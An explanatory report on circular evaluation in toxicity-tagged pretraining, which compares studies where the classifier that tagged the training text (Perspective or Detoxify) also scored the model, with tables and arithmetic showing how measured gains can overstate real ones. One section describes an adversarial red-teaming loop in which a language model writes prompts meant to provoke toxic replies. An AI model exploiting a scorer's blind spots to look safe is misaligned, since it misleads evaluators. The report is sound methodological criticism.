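# Circular evaluation in toxicity-tagged pretraining: when one classifier both labels the training text and scores the model

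## What is toxicity-tagged pretraining, and where does the classifier come in?

In toxicity-tagged pretraining, a language model trains on text tagged for offensiveness. Before training, the developer uses an automatic classifier to score each piece of text and puts a tag such as "good" or "bad" in front of it based on the score. The model then trains on the tags and text together. When someone later gives it the "good" tag, it continues with the kind of text that followed that tag in training. The developer hopes the model will learn from abusive text without writing any.

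Pretraining is the first and longest stage in making a language model. The developer collects a very large amount of text, mostly from the web, cuts it into tokens (words or fragments of words) and adjusts the model so that it gives a high probability to each token given the tokens before it. This objective does not distinguish courteous sentences from insulting ones, so a model that fits web text well also learns to reproduce some of its abuse. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) reports that a classifier flagged 4.3% of the documents in the training corpus of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, as toxic.

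### Conditional training, step by step

Toxicity-tagged pretraining is a form of conditional training, which means training a language model on text marked with tags that describe it, so that a tag can steer the output later. The tags can describe anything, such as the website a text came from. Gehman and colleagues continued GPT-2's pretraining on about 150,000 documents tagged "toxic" or "nontoxic". Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, instead used tags from the beginning of pretraining. They trained a small model of 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens, using the following procedure for toxicity.

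1. A program splits every training document into sentences.
2. A toxicity classifier called Detoxify gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1.
3. The researchers compare the score with a fixed threshold, which they set at 0.00056.
4. A sentence on the low side of the threshold gets a "good" tag in front of it, and any other sentence gets a "bad" tag. A random 1% of sentences get no tag, so that the model also meets plain text.
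5. The model trains as usual, predicting the next token, with the tags treated as ordinary tokens.
6. To generate text, the researchers give the model the "good" tag and let it continue. They block both tags from appearing in the output.

If a document consists of sentences x₁ to xₙ with tags c₁ to cₙ, training maximises the log-likelihood of tags and text together:

log π(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ)

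Here π is the probability that the model assigns. Ordinary pretraining uses the same formula without the c's. Because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its parts, the expression splits into terms for the tags, each given everything before it, and terms for the sentences, each given its own tag and everything before it. The sentence terms make steering possible. The tag terms train the model to predict the classifier's verdict on the next sentence. The model's only information about which text is toxic comes from the c's, which are a classifier's output cut at a threshold.

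That threshold is stricter than the words "good" and "bad" suggest. A sentence counts as "bad" even if Detoxify gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being toxic, although by the classifier's own estimate nearly all such sentences are harmless. In this study, a "bad" sentence is any sentence outside the group Detoxify is most certain is harmless, so it need not be offensive.

The obvious alternative to conditional training is filtering, which uses the same kind of score but deletes the flagged text before training. This can remove much of the data. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) filtered a large web corpus at three cut-offs. Removing documents that scored above 0.2 left 85% of the corpus, a cut-off of 0.1 left 57%, and a cut-off of 0.05 left only 22%. Conditional training keeps all the text, so the model can still learn grammar and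 facts from a flagged sentence. The tag is supposed to stop the model from imitating that sentence's style when it generates text under the "good" tag.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained it with a single tag that marks potentially unsafe passages. During generation, a search procedure favours continuations that the model is unlikely to follow with that tag. Their classifiers also cover harms other than toxicity, such as fraud and malware, but have the same role in the pipeline. Below, "tagger" means the classifier whose scores decide the tags, and "scorer" means the program or person that judges the trained model's output.

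### Perspective and Detoxify

Most of this literature relies on two classifiers. One is Perspective API, a free online service launched in 2017 by Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives its last day as 31 December 2026. Its first customers were news sites. Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, says that moderators at the New York Times were reading about 11,000 comments a day, and that because of this workload the paper allowed comments on only about one article in ten. Perspective gives a piece of text a score between 0 and 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Rieder and Skop's *The fabrics of machine moderation* (2021) reports that at least ten crowd workers rated each training comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic"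 to "not toxic", without seeing the conversation around it.

Detoxify is a family of publicly downloadable classifiers from Unitary, a content-moderation company. Unitary trained them on comments that Jigsaw had released for three public competitions, so Detoxify and Jigsaw's own classifier have related origins. Korbak and colleagues used the "unbiased" version, whose training data was meant to reduce false alarms over mentions of identity. Unitary warns that Detoxify will probably rate a comment containing swear words as toxic whatever its tone, even if it is joking or self-mocking.

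Scores from both tools are probabilities. Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user in a GitHub discussion of Detoxify, gives the example of a blunt insult that scores 0.8, meaning that 8 out of 10 people would perceive it as toxic. Welbl and colleagues point out that text scoring 0.7 isn't necessarily more severe than text scoring 0.5, only more likely to be toxic. A mild insult that everyone recognises can therefore score higher than a veiled threat.

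A classifier does the tagging because there is too much text for people to judge. The Korbak experiment used 3.32 billion tokens, which is tiny by current standards. Assuming 25 tokens per sentence and five seconds per judgement, one person would need about 90 working years to tag them. Gehman and colleagues, who scored at least 80 gigabytes of text, give scale as their reason for relying on Perspective. Lucy Vasserman, the service's lead engineer, recalled in an interview excerpted by OODA Loop that AI developers would bring "millions or billions of pieces of text" and ask for scores within a day or a week.

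Developers wanted those scores for two purposes. In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Vasserman recommends Perspective both for judging a model's training data and for measuring the toxicity of the finished model's output. Each use makes sense by itself, but the rest of this report covers the problem that arises when one study does both.

### RealToxicityPrompts

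The standard test for the second purpose is RealToxicityPrompts, from the paper of the same name by Gehman and colleagues. They took sentences from a corpus of English web pages, scored them with Perspective, and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale (0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5 and so on), for 100,000 in all. Toxic sentences are rare on the web, so a simple random sample would have included few of them. The researchers then cut each sentence in half and kept the first half as a prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts score 0.5 or more by themselves and count as "toxic"; the rest count as "non-toxic".

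The model being tested writes 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long, and Perspective scores them all. Two metrics summarise the scores. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores above 0.5.

Suppose a test had only three prompts, and the highest-scoring continuations came out like this:

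| Prompt | Highest of 25 scores | Any score above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | yes |
| B | 0.48 | no |
| C | 0.20 | no |

Expected maximum toxicity is (0.82 + 0.48 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.50, and toxicity probability is one in three, or 0.33. The unmodified GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48 on the real non-toxic prompts, and 0.75 and 0.88 on the toxic ones.

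For each prompt, both figures depend only on the highest-scoring of the 25 continuations. If prompt A had produced ten continuations above 0.5 instead of one, neither figure would change as long as the highest score stayed at 0.82. Since a score expresses certainty, expected maximum toxicity measures Perspective's certainty about the highest-scoring continuation, which may not be the most hurtful one. One false alarm among the 25 is enough to count a prompt against the model, and abuse that Perspective misses doesn't raise either figure.

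### Where a classifier can enter a study

Tagging is the most visible place. Here the classifier decides what "good" means for the model, one sentence or document at a time.

A classifier can also take part in the choice of threshold and other settings. Korbak and colleagues tried several thresholds and chose among them partly by the Detoxify scores of the resulting models' output, alongside a measure of general ability. The winning threshold is thus one that did well by Detoxify's standard. Jigsaw's own guidance, as the software vendor ModsysML reproduces it, is to use high cut-offs of 0.9 or 0.95 when filtering training data, because low ones increase the risk of bias. The cut-offs of 0.05 to 0.2 in Welbl and colleagues' experiments are far below that. (Korbak and colleagues' 0.00056 is lower still, but it refers to a different classifier, so the comparison is loose.)

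The classifier's role in choosing test prompts is easier to overlook. In RealToxicityPrompts, Perspective scores determined the mixture of prompts and still determine which of them count as toxic. Korbak and colleagues also ran an adversarial test, in which another language model wrote prompts meant to provoke offensive replies. In each round, that model received examples from the prompts so far, and a prompt was more likely to be chosen as an example if the replies to it had high Detoxify scores. A prompt that provoked a kind of abuse Detoxify misses therefore had little chance of being used to generate more prompts like it.

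The last step is to score the models' outputs. For their main result, Korbak and colleagues scored 4,096 samples from each model with Detoxify, the same classifier that had supplied the tags. The average toxicity score of the model trained with tags was less than a tenth of the ordinary model's.

Researchers have been aware of this danger for some time. Welbl and colleagues tested a method that discards toxic outputs as the model generates them, and they trained a separate classifier for it to avoid using Perspective for both filtering and evaluation. But they did use Perspective to filter the training data, because it most closely matched the target of their automatic evaluation. That choice is sensible if the aim is a low benchmark score, but it makes the score harder to interpret. They also had human raters evaluate the outputs.

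### Circular evaluation and the two claims

An evaluation is circular when the classifier that scores the model also tagged the training text, or shares training data or labels with the tagger, so that both make the same mistakes. For example, if the tagger mistakes sarcastic abuse for harmless text, the model learns to write sarcastic abuse under the "good" tag, and a scorer that makes the same mistake passes it. Using the classifier to pick the threshold or the prompts as well makes the evaluation more circular, but neither choice makes it circular on its own.

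A tagged model can avoid circular evaluation even when a familiar classifier scores it. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models trained on text preceded by its web address. Detoxify rates their output as less toxic when the prompt begins with the address of the English Wikipedia. Detoxify can misjudge that output too, but it wasn't used to create the tags, so the models could not have learned its errors from them.

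The value of a circular evaluation depends on which of two claims it is meant to support. The first is that the model follows the tag, meaning that the tagger would label text generated under "good" as "good". This property is called tag control, and the tagger is the right tool for measuring it because the tag has no other definition. The second claim is that people would find the text less toxic. Here the tagger is only a proxy for human judgment, and the model was trained on that proxy's labels.

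To check how well Perspective stands in for human judgement, Gehman and colleagues compared its ratings with their own. They found 88% agreement on 100 web documents but 80% on 100 GPT-2 texts, and the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.65. These figures are rough because the samples are small and the raters were three of the paper's authors, but one would expect a drop when a classifier trained on people's comments scores machine-written text. Welbl and colleagues hold that human judgement must ultimately define the benefits of reducing toxicity. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) still uses the prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, six years after their release, but describes classifier scores on them as a standardised comparison, "not as ground truth".

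Human judgements of toxicity also vary. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), raters disagreed to some extent on 85% of the comments. Anyone claiming that text has become less toxic to people therefore needs to specify which people, and how many of them have to agree.

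## Which studies graded their models with the classifier that tagged the text?

Three studies added toxicity tags to pretraining text and used the same classifier for tagging and for their main toxicity results. Gehman and colleagues used Perspective, as did Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*. Korbak and colleagues used Detoxify. None of the three papers reports human ratings or a second classifier's scores for text generated by models trained on tagged text. The measured improvement ranges from slight to more than tenfold, and Korbak and colleagues used the classifier for many more purposes than the other two studies did.

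### A circular evaluation with a small effect

Tagging was one of several ways of detoxifying GPT-2 that Gehman and colleagues compared in 2020. They drew their roughly 150,000 documents at random from an open replica of GPT-2's training corpus, put a tag at the head of each, and trained GPT-2 on them for three passes. For the test they put the "nontoxic" tag in front of every prompt. As a rival method they continued training, without tags, on a similar number of documents from the bottom 2% of Perspective scores. Perspective then scored the output of both models. These are the toxicity probabilities:

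| Model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unmodified | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Further training with tags | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Further training on the least toxic documents | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

Tagging barely helped, with expected maximum toxicity falling only from 0.44 to 0.42 without a prompt. Circular evaluation therefore doesn't guarantee a good score, because the model still has to learn to produce text that the classifier scores as less toxic, and here it mostly didn't. The evaluation in the bottom row is just as circular as the one in the middle row, because those training documents were also selected using Perspective, but the effect is several times larger.

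A likely reason for the weak result is that the "nontoxic" tag carried almost no information. Perspective rates only 2.1% of the documents in that corpus as toxic at a cut-off of 0.5. The paper gives no separate cut-off for the tags, but if it was also 0.5, about 3,000 of the 150,000 documents were tagged "toxic" and the other 98% "nontoxic". Text tagged "nontoxic" would then be nearly the same as ordinary web text, so even a model that followed the tag perfectly would barely change its output. The tag's position may also have weakened its effect, because each tag stood at the start of a whole document, far from most of the words it described. Gehman and colleagues did not test either explanation.

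They did warn, though, that the detector's biases limit the conclusions that can be drawn about any detoxification method. They also asked whether the biases of a model that selects training data might carry over into the behaviour of the language model trained on it. They checked Perspective by hand on web documents and GPT-2 text, but report no such check for the tagged model.

### Detoxify from the threshold to the final score

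Korbak and colleagues disclose that they used the same scorers in training and evaluation. For their main toxicity result, the models generated samples of 10 to 128 tokens without a prompt. The average Detoxify score was 0.0141 for the ordinary model and 0.0011 for the model trained with tags and started on the "good" tag, a roughly thirteenfold difference.

Both averages are low. Detoxify gave the ordinary model's text an average toxicity probability of 1.4%, so by its standard most of that text was already harmless, and the improvement comes from making fairly rare toxic text rarer. The worst-scoring samples showed drops of a similar size.

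The average scores measure tag control less directly than they appear to. In training, a sentence was tagged "good" only if it scored below 0.00056, while outputs generated under that tag averaged 0.0011, about twice the cut-off. A few high scores can raise an average, so most outputs may still fall below the cut-off, but confirming that would require counting them. The cut-off also applied to single sentences, whereas the average is over whole generated samples. Detoxify tagged the training text by sentence because its own training data consisted of short comments.

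Between tagging the text and scoring the final models, the researchers also used Detoxify to help choose the threshold, as described above, and the settings of the rival methods. The paper's appendix lists 0.00078 as the cut-off for filtering and for unlikelihood training, a method that lowers the probability of the words in flagged sentences instead of tagging them. The researchers set the learning rate and batch size without Detoxify, based on how well each model predicted its training text.

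Detoxify also guided the adversarial test. The test began with prompts from the "challenging" part of RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues had selected because every model in a group produced at least one continuation that Perspective scored at 0.9. In each of ten rounds, the model being tested generated 512 replies to every new prompt, and Detoxify scored the replies. The researchers then gave InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, four examples from the pool, and it generated 20 samples of new prompts. They ran the full procedure ten times for each model.

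The researchers had first tuned the number of examples and samples to get the highest possible Detoxify scores from the ordinary model, so the attack was fitted to the model that the tagged one had to beat. The best prompts it found drew replies with an average Detoxify score of 0.96 from the ordinary model and 0.16 from the tagged one. Scores were still rising for every method after the tenth round, which the researchers took as a sign that none of their models was fully safe.

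They found it odd that the model with unlikelihood training was by far the most robust in this test on toxicity but the least robust in a parallel test on personal data. They checked the model on a fixed set of challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and its robustness held up. This check no longer used Detoxify to search for prompts, but still used it for scoring. It can therefore rule out an accident of the search, but not the possibility that the model had learned to produce text that Detoxify underrates.

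The paper's evidence that tagging only slightly reduced the model's language ability is stronger, because none of it comes from Detoxify. The researchers measured how far the model's predictions departed from GPT-3's, tested whether it could guess the last word of a passage, and fine-tuned it on eight standard language tasks, where it averaged 71.4 against 72.1 for the ordinary model.

Circular grading is less of a concern for some of the other toxicity comparisons than for the headline thirteenfold one. Korbak and colleagues trained models by five methods that all used Detoxify's scores, and two of these, which give more weight to sentences with better scores, improved only slightly on ordinary training. They also compared tagging throughout pretraining with tagging only in the last half or the last tenth, and found that tagging from the beginning worked much better. When all the models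 being compared were trained with Detoxify's scores, grading them with Detoxify is less likely to explain why one did better. In the thirteenfold comparison, only one of the two models was trained with those scores.

The paper's other two experiments help explain this design. The researchers also trained models to avoid leaking personal data and to write Python code that follows PEP 8, the language's official style guide. In all three experiments, they tagged the training data with a program that scores text, then used the same program to score the model's output. This is nearly harmless for Python style, because PEP 8 is a published set of rules and a program that checks code against them measures something very close to the goal. Personal data is harder to detect, since the detector has to recognise names and addresses that fit no fixed pattern. Toxicity has no published rules, and Detoxify's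 score is a prediction of what raters would have called toxic. Yet the researchers describe all three results as text that better satisfies human preferences.

Later in 2023 Korbak and colleagues wrote that a follow-up, Google's PaLM 2, had obtained good toxicity results with tags on only a fraction of the pretraining data. They named neither the tagger nor the scorer, so their remark is evidence that a large commercial model used the technique, but not that its evaluation was circular.

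### Perspective tags on 2,000-token samples

Prabhumoye and colleagues at NVIDIA tagged much more data and much longer texts. They split their corpus into 2,000-token samples and scored each one with Perspective. Samples scoring below 0.1 (about 35%) could receive a non-toxic tag, and those scoring 0.5 or above (4%) could receive a toxic one. They left the rest unchanged.

They tried two kinds of tag. One was a label with a number, such as "toxicity: 0.1" or "toxicity: 0.5", which they added to 90% of the toxic samples and half of the clean ones. The other was a short instruction or statement in English, such as "This is a non-toxic post", which they added to 90% of both the toxic and the clean samples. With each kind, they left some eligible samples untagged so that the model would also see such text without a tag. Most of the corpus was untagged, including 65% of it when they used the English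 tags.

The researchers trained models from scratch with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and later one with 8.3 billion, on up to 150 million samples, or about 300 billion tokens. They tested them on the full set of about 100,000 RealToxicityPrompts, once with the plain prompts and once with the non-toxic tag in front. For comparison they trained a filtered model, in which clean samples replaced the 4% that Perspective had scored at 0.5 or above. The toxicity probabilities for the English tags and 150 million samples were as follows:

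| Parameters | Ordinary model | Filtered model | Tagged model, plain prompt | Tagged model, non-toxic tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 357 million | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 8.3 billion | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

Averaged over the two smaller sizes and two amounts of data, the tag lowered toxicity probability by 61%, compared with 17% for filtering. Without the tag, the models trained on tagged text were only a little better than ordinary models and worse than those trained on filtered text. Nearly all of the improvement therefore depended on using the tag, which is strong evidence that the models had learned to follow it.

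A sentence like "This is a non-toxic post" might steer even a model that had never trained on tags, because of what the words mean, and the paper gives no figures for an ordinary model with that sentence in front of its prompts. Two other results suggest that the wording isn't the main cause. The bare label "toxicity: 0.1" worked almost as well, with a toxicity probability of 0.16 for the 1.3-billion-parameter model. The reduction in toxicity, as measured by Perspective, also grew as more of the clean training samples carried tags based on Perspective's labels. In the 357-million-parameter model with 150 million samples, toxicity probability fell by 27% when 11% of the clean samples were tagged, by 48% when half were, and by 60% at the usual 90%. The order was the same in all four combinations of model size and data.

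One weakness of the labels is that Perspective's score depends on how the text is split. Prabhumoye and colleagues tested this on ten documents. One scored 0.085 as a whole but 0.205 when they split it into 2,000-character pieces and averaged the scores. Under the study's thresholds, the first score makes the document non-toxic and the second leaves it too doubtful to tag. The researchers concluded that each sample needs its own score, so they split the text into samples before scoring it.

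Perspective may have scored only part of each sample the NVIDIA team tagged. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of any input, a limit missing from its documentation. A 2,000-token sample has about 10,000 characters by the NVIDIA team's rule of thumb, so if the limit applied to their requests, each tag was based on roughly the first twentieth of the sample. The limit would also explain why whole documents and averaged pieces scored so differently, although there could be other reasons. The continuations in the test were at most 20 tokens long, so Perspective would have scored them in full.

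The researchers also used Perspective to choose the data for the filtered model, and they included its two toxicity metrics in the average gain over eleven tasks that they used to rank their methods. But as far as the paper describes, they didn't use Perspective scores to search for prompts or to help set the thresholds, so the design is simpler than the one Korbak and colleagues used.

The researchers justify using only Perspective to score toxicity by citing a correlation of 0.97 between its scores and human ratings, from Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*. Three of the four NVIDIA researchers had co-written that paper, which tested a different method. In their limitations section, they acknowledge that Perspective is biased against marginalised groups and that inaccurate scores would harm the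 method. They discuss how a wrong score leads to a wrong tag in training, but not how the same error in evaluation would hide the resulting harm.

The paper's one piece of evidence from outside the circular evaluation comes from four tests of recognising offensive text, such as deciding whether a post is an intentional insult. The labels for these tests did not come from Perspective. On average, the tagged models did 1.3% better than ordinary ones, and the filtered models did 2.5% better. Tagging therefore had no advantage over filtering here, but it had evidently not stopped the models from recognising offensive text. However, the tests did not measure whether the models write offensive text, which a model can do even if it recognises it.

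### Tags that come from the web address

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, a 2025 paper from Princeton, is the contrast case. The researchers wanted models to learn faster from mixed web text, and reducing toxicity was a side benefit. For the first 90% of training, they put each page's web address, shortened to its domain name, before the text. They left the addresses out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. Unlike Korbak and colleagues, they did not train the model to predict the tags, only the text that follows.

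For the toxicity test, the researchers closely followed the Korbak procedure, with 4,096 samples of 10 to 128 tokens, the same sampling settings and the same version of Detoxify. Their model had 1.6 billion parameters and was trained on 160 billion tokens. When prompted with the Wikipedia address, it was several times less likely to write toxic text than an ordinary model with no prompt. The address also lowered the ordinary model's toxicity score, but by less, presumably because web addresses appear in plain web text too.

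This result is better evidence about how people experience the text than an equally large drop in the Korbak design would be, because the addresses don't come from Detoxify.

Only Detoxify measured this drop. Starting with a Wikipedia address changes the text's subject and style as well as its toxicity, and Unitary's own warning about swear words suggests that Detoxify will give formal prose a low toxicity score whatever its content. A condescending or bigoted passage in an encyclopaedic tone could pass. The difference between this drop and the thirteenfold one can't be attributed to circularity, because the models differ more than tenfold in size and were trained on different corpora. But this drop does show that tags can lower a Detoxify score without having come from Detoxify.

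### The designs side by side

The table sets out the four designs. "Other uses" means any part that the tagging or scoring classifier played besides those two jobs.

| Study | Tagger | Unit tagged | Threshold | Scorer | Other uses | Independent check on tagged model's toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues | Perspective | Document | Not stated for tags; 0.5 elsewhere | Perspective | Selecting test prompts and the rival method's documents | None |
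| Korbak and colleagues | Detoxify | Sentence | 0.00056 | Detoxify | Choosing the threshold; tuning and guiding the attack | None |
| Prabhumoye and colleagues | Perspective | 2,000-token sample | Below 0.1 non-toxic; 0.5 or more toxic | Perspective | Filtering the rival model's data; ranking methods | None |
| *Metadata Conditioning* | None (web address) | Document | None | Detoxify | None | Scorer independent of tags; no human ratings |

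The sizes of the effects don't follow the degree of circularity in any simple way. Gehman and colleagues and the NVIDIA team used the same tagger, scorer and prompts, yet the tag cut toxicity probability by at most a fifth in Gehman's study and by about 60% in NVIDIA's. Part of the gap is probably due to how selective the "good" tag was. It covered perhaps 98% of the documents in Gehman's study, while only the cleanest 35% of samples were eligible for it in NVIDIA's.

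In filtering experiments by Prabhumoye and colleagues, stricter use of the classifier also improved the score it gave the model. With a 357-million-parameter model, lowering the cut-off for removing samples from 0.5 to 0.4 and then to 0.35 increased the reduction in toxicity probability from 19% to 31% and then to 37%. Among other differences, the NVIDIA models were trained with the tags throughout, whereas Gehman and colleagues used them only in a short period of further training after GPT-2's original training had finished.

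A very strict threshold keeps more real abuse out of the "good" text, because it excludes even sentences with only slightly raised toxicity scores. But it also makes the "good" tag depend on small score differences among harmless sentences, as happens with the cut-off that Korbak and colleagues chose.

### Safety labels in pretraining since 2025

More recent work covers harm in general rather than just toxicity, and uses purpose-built classifiers instead of the Jigsaw family. Maini and colleagues insert a warning tag only into passages that their safety classifier flags, at random positions amounting to 5% of the passage's length.

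The search procedure that avoids this tag lets the classifier influence generation as well as training. In the older designs, the classifier had no role after training, and the "good" tag steered generation. Here, the search selects continuations using the model's prediction of how the classifier would label them. Harmful text that the classifier mistakes for safe gets no tag in training and no penalty during generation. If the same classifier then scored the output, it would miss that text again, though human raters or a classifier trained on different data could still catch it.

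*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a later project that used this tagger, provides direct evidence of how often it is wrong. The project ran the classifier over about 1.15 trillion tokens of web and other text. The classifier sorts documents into six levels from "safe" to "severe", and it placed 4.7% of the documents, after removal of duplicates, at the third level of harm or higher. The project then audited 975 documents that the classifier had labeled severe. The audit confirmed that label for 2.7% of them, about 26 documents, and judged 61% to be benign. Typical false alarms were domain-ownership lookups, lists of piracy keywords, search-engine spam, chemical safety sheets and source code.

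A model that learned to avoid "severe" text by these labels would mostly learn to avoid technical boilerplate. If the same classifier then scored the model's output, it would make the circular error of counting less boilerplate as less harm. The audit is a limited guide to the Maini study, because it covers a different corpus and "severe" documents are a small part of what the classifier flags. In a further 1,000 documents at the two levels below "severe", the audit found only three that deserved the "severe" label, so the classifier seldom understates the harm in documents it flags. But neither sample includes documents rated safe, so the audit can't measure the harm the classifier missed there.

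*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) uses toxicity scores instead of visible tags. A small, fast classifier scores each sentence from 0 to 1, and the score determines how training treats its words, so that the model can learn from toxic text as context without learning to produce it. In the experiments, about 5% of the last four billion training tokens for OLMo 1B, an open model with a billion parameters, were replaced with toxic Reddit posts.

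Before scoring any sentences, the researchers selected Reddit documents that had failed the toxicity filter of Dolma, the open corpus behind OLMo. The sentence classifier also comes from the Dolma project. Posts that are abusive in ways the Dolma filter misses were therefore unlikely to be in the experiment. The researchers stress that their method works with any toxicity detector, and Prabhumoye and colleagues say the same of theirs. That is a fair point about the method, but a particular result still depends on the detector used to produce it and on whether a different one scored the model.

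### How common is the pattern?

The best count comes from Hartmann and colleagues, who searched systematically for research that uses or studies Perspective and found 241 papers. They set aside 18 that criticise the tool in general terms and sorted the other 223 by use:

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| A system to compare other toxicity detectors with | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
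| Measuring online discussion in social science | 50 |
| Filtering pretraining data | 29 |

So 90 papers, or 40% of those sorted, used Perspective to filter a language model's training text or to evaluate the model. The four counts add up to exactly 223, which means that each paper has a single label, so the survey doesn't show how many papers did both. Hartmann and colleagues give Welbl and colleagues as an example of filtering and Gehman and colleagues as an example of evaluation, but each of those teams did both. The number of papers that did both is therefore at least two and could in principle be as high as 90. The survey also covers only Perspective, so it was not designed to find studies that used Detoxify for both tasks, as Korbak and colleagues did.

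Hartmann and colleagues argue that the damage goes beyond single studies. They describe researchers using Perspective's scores as training labels, testing the resulting models on benchmarks that Perspective has labelled, and grading the models' output with Perspective. A model that has absorbed Perspective's errors does well because the benchmark contains the same errors. They call this amplification, in which a mistake made when Perspective filters the corpus is confirmed when it grades the model. They say filtering is especially hard to detect afterwards. If Perspective wrongly removes text in a dialect it tends to misclassify, the model never learns that dialect, and a toxicity score will not show the loss.

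The argument changes somewhat for tagged pretraining, because tagging leaves the misjudged text in the corpus. This is why Prabhumoye and colleagues recommend it over filtering. The model can still learn the dialect, but it learns it under the wrong tag or under none, so it may avoid the dialect when someone asks for "non-toxic" text.

The survey paper also describes a less obvious circularity in tests of Perspective itself. Some of the 83 comparison papers measure how well Perspective agrees with a benchmark's labels. When the benchmark is about toxicity, rather than hate speech or offensive language, its labels usually derive from the annotation scheme behind Perspective's own training data. Good agreement then shows that Perspective has learned the scheme, but not that the scheme captures what people mean by toxic, so citing such a test to justify using Perspective as a scorer is still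 circular.

This position paper bases its claims about the self-reinforcing loop on "convergent qualitative evidence and the bibliographic search". It also concedes that Perspective's faults are unusually visible because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that closed competitors may be no better. The paper does not measure how much circular scoring adds to a reported improvement, and the three tagging studies can't supply that figure either. Estimating it would require people, or a classifier with no connection to the tags, to judge the text that a tagged model wrote and the tagger approved.

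## How can the same classifier overstate success?

Simple arithmetic shows how circular scoring overstates an improvement and how large the overstatement can get. It needs three quantities. The true toxic rate, p, is the share of texts that people would call toxic. Sensitivity, s, is the share of those toxic texts that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless texts that it flags by mistake. The rate that the classifier measures combines correct flags with false alarms:

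measured rate = sp + f(1 − p)

Suppose that 5% of the training text is toxic, and that the classifier flags 80% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. (These numbers are illustrative and do not describe Perspective or Detoxify.) Out of 1,000 texts, the tagger then produces these groups:

| | Truly toxic | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged "bad" | 40 | 19 | 59 |
| Tagged "good" | 10 | 931 | 941 |
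| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The measured rate is 5.9%, close to the true 5% because the ten misses partly offset the 19 false alarms.

Now suppose a model learns the "good" tag perfectly, so that its output under that tag has the same composition as the 941 texts the tagger passed. Ten of those are toxic, so the true toxic rate of the output is 10/941, or 1.06%. In general it is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

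If the same classifier scores this output, it measures a toxic rate of zero, because the output contains only the kinds of text that it passes. The remaining 1.06% is toxic text that the classifier fails to flag.

Real models follow tags imperfectly. Suppose 1% of the outputs resemble "bad" text instead. Of the 59 texts tagged "bad", 40 (67.8%) are toxic, so the true toxic rate of the output is 0.99 × 1.06% + 0.01 × 67.8% = 1.73%. The classifier flags only that 1%, so the measured rate falls 5.9-fold, from 5.9% to 1.0%, while the true rate falls 2.9-fold, from 5% to 1.73%.

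The gap widens as the model gets better at following the tag:

| Measured rate after tagging | True toxic rate | Apparent reduction | Real reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.07% | 2.0-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 1% | 1.73% | 5.9-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 0.5% | 1.40% | 11.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 0.1% | 1.13% | 59-fold | 4.4-fold |
| 0 | 1.06% | unlimited | 4.7-fold |

The apparent reduction has no upper limit, but the real reduction can't exceed a factor of (1 − m)/(1 − s), where m is the measured rate before tagging and s is the classifier's sensitivity. Here the limit is 0.941/0.2, or 4.7. It depends mainly on sensitivity, since better tag-following cannot remove toxic text that was tagged "good" in training.

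Tagging also makes the classifier worse at detecting toxicity in the tagged model's outputs. On ordinary text, the classifier catches 80% of toxic text. When 1% of the tagged model's outputs resemble "bad" text, it catches only 39% of the toxic outputs, because tagging has removed most of the toxicity it can detect. A researcher who validated the classifier on ordinary text and assumed that the 80% still applied would underestimate the model's toxicity.

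### What the arithmetic assumes

The calculation treats toxicity as a yes-or-no fact and uses the same cut-off for tagging and scoring. Korbak and colleagues tagged with a far stricter cut-off than anyone would use to call a text toxic, which raises both sensitivity and the false-positive rate. If a strict cut-off flagged 95% of toxic text and half of all harmless text, only 0.5% of the "good" text would be toxic, and the largest possible real reduction would be about 9.5-fold. The toxic text still missed would mainly be text that the classifier gives a very low toxicity score.

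Another assumption, which is unlikely to hold exactly, is that training text and model output contain the same mix of material apart from the effect of the tag. Korbak and colleagues generated their samples at a temperature of 0.7 and restricted each choice to the most likely words that together made up 90% of the probability. Both settings favour common phrasing, so they could make rare kinds of abuse that the classifier misses rarer and common kinds more frequent. Prompts also affect the mix, because a model continuing a hostile sentence will produce different material from ordinary web text.

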